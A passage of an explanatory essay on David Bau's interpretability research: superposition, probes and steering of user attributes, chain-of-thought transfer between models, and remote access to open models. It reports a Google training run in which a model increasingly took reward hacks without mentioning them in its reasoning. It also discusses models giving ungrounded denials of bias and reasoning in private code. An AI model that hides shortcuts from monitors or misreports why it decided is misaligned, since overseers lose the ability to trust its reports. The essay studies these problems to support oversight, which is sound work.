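The $x$'s are the activations of $n$ neurons, and the fixed weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose one neuron's activation is $s+b$ and another's is $s-b$, where $s$ measures how strongly the input suggests soccer and $b$ how strongly it suggests basketball. Neither neuron represents a single sport, but both sports are linearly encoded, because half the neurons' sum gives $s$ and half their difference gives $b$. Bau told Mounk that such a direction is only one layer away from being a neuron, because an extra layer could compute the weighted sum and pass it on as a single number.

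A third sport would have to share the same two neurons, so no readout could recover all three exactly in every case. Researchers call it superposition when a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The show notes of Trazzi's 2023 interview with Bau list superposition as a topic, along with where the key-value picture breaks down and where the Eiffel Tower "is". In his February class, Bau mentioned the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore represent many concepts with little overlap between any two. These small overlaps would cause the interference Bau considers unavoidable, and that interference could add up over a thousand edits.

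A direction also doesn't determine which layer to edit. One that means "in Paris" could pass through many layers, and an edit at any of several of them could replace it with "in Rome". This account fits what Hase and colleagues found better than Bau's image of a little organ does. It is still consistent with his main discovery, that a small and calculable change is enough to alter a fact, but it doesn't require the change to happen in one place.

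## Why does Bau think AI safety needs interpretability?

In the June 2026 conversation, Mounk asked Bau why it matters whether a network keeps a concept in one direction or spreads it out. Bau replied that people have to find out which concepts a network represents before they can know whether it is lying. In his example, an AI rejects a woman's loan application. She asks whether it did so because she is female, and it answers that it does not know her gender.

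Bau argues that the model's denial is worthless as evidence, because developers train models not to show gender bias in their text. A model would therefore write that it hadn't used her gender even if it had. To check, Bau would ask his two questions about the model's activations: whether they contain her gender, and whether the decision depends on it.

He applies the same reasoning to chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. He considers it worth auditing, but only "a half step beyond" asking the model to explain itself. Models switch between English and Chinese unless developers train them to reason readably, and they could also use ordinary English words to mean something else. Bau adds that when developers train biased or offensive text out of a model's answers, it tends to disappear from the reasoning too, even if the bias still affects the decision.

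The stakes are higher in his other example, an AI that runs military logistics and assures its operators that it would never send weapons to an insecure site. Bau wants to know whether such a statement has "grounding", meaning that it is connected to whatever drives the model's choices. He illustrates this with a model that says it likes cherry ice cream. A researcher finds the representation the model uses to say this and changes it, and the model now says it dislikes cherry. If the model also stops choosing cherry, its statement was grounded, but if it still chooses cherry, the researcher has changed only what it says.

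A test like this would be most valuable in situations where nobody has observed the model's behavior. Trazzi's 2023 interview with Bau covers how models behave outside their training domain and how to predict which uses will become dangerous.

### Can the written reasoning be trusted?

Mounk asked whether one company's model could make sense of another's private notes. Bau described an experiment by his doctoral student Koyena Pal, who transplanted chains of thought between models. He said other models tended to reach similar conclusions when given the stronger models' reasoning, which he called more "persuasive".

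In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. One model reasoned about a problem, and a separate program deleted any answer stated outright in that reasoning. The team then replaced a second model's own reasoning with the remaining text and let that model answer. On 100 medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised the rate at which models agreed from 25% to 66%. On problems where the models had to work out an instruction from examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

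The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning, but 24% with the smallest model's reasoning. OpenThinker-7B improved from 24% with its own reasoning to 44% with GPT-OSS's. So the models followed bad reasoning as well as good, which Bau doesn't mention in his summary.

His word "persuasive" fits another of the paper's results better. Pal and colleagues gave two small models further training on medical calculations and passed their reasoning to five other models. Training made one model's reasoning more convincing but no more useful, since agreement among the five rose from 11% to 39% while their accuracy stayed at about 30%. With the other model, agreement and accuracy both rose.

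Bau also told Mounk that people found the more effective reasoning easier to understand, but warned that this was only a perception. The evidence comes from 15 researchers who rated reasoning from four sources, often without the medical knowledge to check it. They found GPT-OSS's reasoning less clear than that of another model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, although the two led other models to correct answers almost equally often (39% and 38% on average).

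These transfers count against Bau's worry that models might reason in a private code, because other models should get little from such a code. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that after reading as little as 20% of a stronger model's reasoning, weaker models solved problems they had previously failed, and that a model with 0.6 billion weights benefited from reading GPT-OSS's reasoning. *CoT-X* (2025) finds that reasoning transfers best within a family of models, so models may still use some private conventions. But neither result shows that the text contains everything behind the original decision. For example, if gender influenced a rejection, a letter that never mentions it could persuade a second model just as well.

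Google has since seen a model's reasoning diverge from its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for "reward hacks", ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of these hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

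In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. But nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the model's reasoning at the end, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have caught most of them.

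This supports Bau's claim that training can separate a model's words from its conduct. It fits less well with his claim that training on answers alone also cleans up the reasoning. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning during training, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This evidence suggests that developers can preserve much of the value of written reasoning by not penalising what it contains, which is Google's policy. Google also found the hacks that the model didn't mention from features of the solutions, without a theory of the model's activations. That works when a shortcut leaves traces in the result, but a loan rejection looks the same whatever caused it.

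### What a chatbot holds about its user

Bau cited a study led by Yida Chen at Harvard as evidence that a model might represent the applicant's gender. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion weights.

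They needed conversations with known users, so they had language models play the users and generated 13,900 synthetic chats. At the end of each chat they added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. They then trained a probe for each category, for example "female", to calculate

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

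Here $x$ is the list of 5,120 activations, $\theta$ is a list of 5,120 weights the probe learns, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the user belongs to the category. The dot product $\theta \cdot x$ is the linear readout from Bau's class, and the rest of the formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

Bau told Mounk that a probe needs to be simple, although he first described it as "a second AI", which makes it sound more powerful than it is. A huge network could guess a user's gender from many clues in the text, and its success would reveal nothing about the chatbot. If one weighted sum is enough to guess the gender, the chatbot has already done most of the computation needed.

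On synthetic chats held out from training, the best probes were 94% to 98% accurate. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes detected information the model had computed, beyond the words of the chat.

Bau also said that a model has a sense of who the user is "within a few words". The trial with real people doesn't support that. Nineteen participants asked the chatbot for help with an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan, and after six turns the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. All 19 had university degrees, nearly all were under 35, and 11 were women, so someone who guessed "adult woman with a degree" every time would have scored over 80%. The probes weren't given any information about who would take part, but the figure is weak evidence that they can distinguish between real users.

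In one case, the dashboard showed a male participant as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to him. The probe was supposed to measure the model's estimate of his gender, and it apparently did so correctly, even though the estimate was wrong.

### From holding to using

Such a match between a probe and the model's behaviour is still only a correlation, like the one between library cards and weight. In his class, Bau showed that an accurate probe can point in the wrong direction. He made up data on students' homework scores and the hours they spent on homework, and trained a probe to separate those who passed the final exam from those who failed. Moving a student towards a pass along the probe's direction meant raising their homework score and cutting their time on homework. This makes sense for prediction, since among students with the same score, those who needed more hours were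 more likely to fail, but it is terrible advice for a teacher. Bau recommended a simpler direction, from the average of the failing students to the average of the passing ones. This direction keeps any variable that matters, if the data contain one, but only changing something can show that the data contain one.

Chen and colleagues made such changes, and their results illustrate his point. Besides the probes for reading, they trained "control" probes on the last token of the user's message, from which the chatbot starts its answer. To make the chatbot treat the user as female, for example, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while it wrote. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then compared the answers written under opposite settings and had to match each to its setting. The table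 gives the results as percentages.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probe: accuracy | 98 | 94 | 96 | 97 |
| Control probe: accuracy | 96 | 91 | 93 | 95 |
| Reading probe: successful interventions | 90 | 80 | 87 | 93 |
| Control probe: successful interventions | 100 | 93 | 100 | 97 |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading every attribute but better at changing the answers. A researcher who chose a direction by accuracy alone would have picked the one that worked less well for interventions.

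Users would want to know about some of the effects. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had offered some before. When a participant did the same, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

For the loan applicant, Bau's test amounts to measuring

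$$\text{effect} = P(\text{reject} \mid x,\ g := \text{female}) - P(\text{reject} \mid x,\ g := \text{male})$$

where $x$ is her application, which stays the same, and $g$ is the model's internal representation of her gender, which the researcher sets. An effect well above zero would mean that the model is more likely to reject her when it represents her as a woman.

An auditor could also submit the application twice, once under a man's name, without access to the model's internals. That may well be enough for a short form, but Bau's examples are cases where it isn't, such as a patient with a ten-megabyte medical history. Gender would appear throughout such a file, and rewriting every trace of it would also change much of the medical information. Editing one concept inside the model is meant to leave the rest of the case unchanged.

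It is unclear whether it does so. Chen and colleagues assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently, but if the directions for gender and income overlap, changing one also changes the other. As with ROME, a strong enough push may also produce an effect that the representation doesn't have in normal use. If nothing changes, the researcher may have picked the wrong direction, as with the exam probe. The test is therefore better at detecting a bias than at ruling one out.

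Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probing and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They therefore want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternative explanations.

### How much understanding is enough?

In 2025, Neel Nanda's team moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering networks and towards partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems. Nanda's post on pragmatic interpretability marked this change, and Bau answered it with his story about Murano.

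Bau's loan example is compatible with that change, since it concerns one concept and one decision and would serve well as the kind of concrete task Nanda asks for. The military example is harder. Showing that a particular promise has grounding would not be enough to make researchers confident that a system will never move weapons dangerously. They would also have to rule out every other representation that could lead it to do so. That comes close to the complete understanding Nanda no longer counts on, and nothing Bau described to Mounk would provide it.

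Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. He finds 99–100% of last-layer neurons easy to interpret in image networks with ordinary architectural improvements. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers would have far less untangling to do. However, a neuron with a clear meaning may still play no part in a given decision.

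Since at least 2023, critics within the field have also demanded that interpretability tools be useful for real engineering. Bau can point to the faulty units he and his colleagues switched off in image generators, and to the Harvard dashboard. With the dashboard, nearly half the participants identified biased answers, including some the researchers hadn't expected, and five said they preferred its controls to writing long prompts. But the study compared the dashboard with an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show whether a good set of test prompts would have exposed the same biases. Bau's case would be stronger with an example of an intervention revealing a harmful bias that other methods had missed.

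### Who gets to look inside

In September 2025, Bau and Mounk discussed computer scientists who accept AI as a black box, and building values into AI. A researcher who wants to see how a model works internally, or to check whether it acts on the values its developers intended, needs access to its activations. Companies that sell access to a closed chatbot generally provide only its text, so Chen and colleagues used a Llama model.

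Few universities can run the largest AI models, even when companies publish the weights. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* offers researchers remote access to this model and several others, including an image generator. Researchers write an experiment in NNsight, an extension to Python, specifying which activations to record or change. NDIF runs it on its own copy of the model and returns the results. A student with a laptop can therefore do the kind of transplant Bau demonstrated to his class, on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 XL.

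The US National Science Foundation funds the project, and the grants database Granted AI lists the amount as $9 million. The project runs on Delta, a University of Illinois computing system that the foundation also supports, and on its newer companion, DeltaAI. The service is running, and NDIF advertises free access for research.

NDIF makes Bau's test affordable, but only for open models. If the bank that rejected the applicant uses a closed model, she depends on the company that built it to run the test and report the result.
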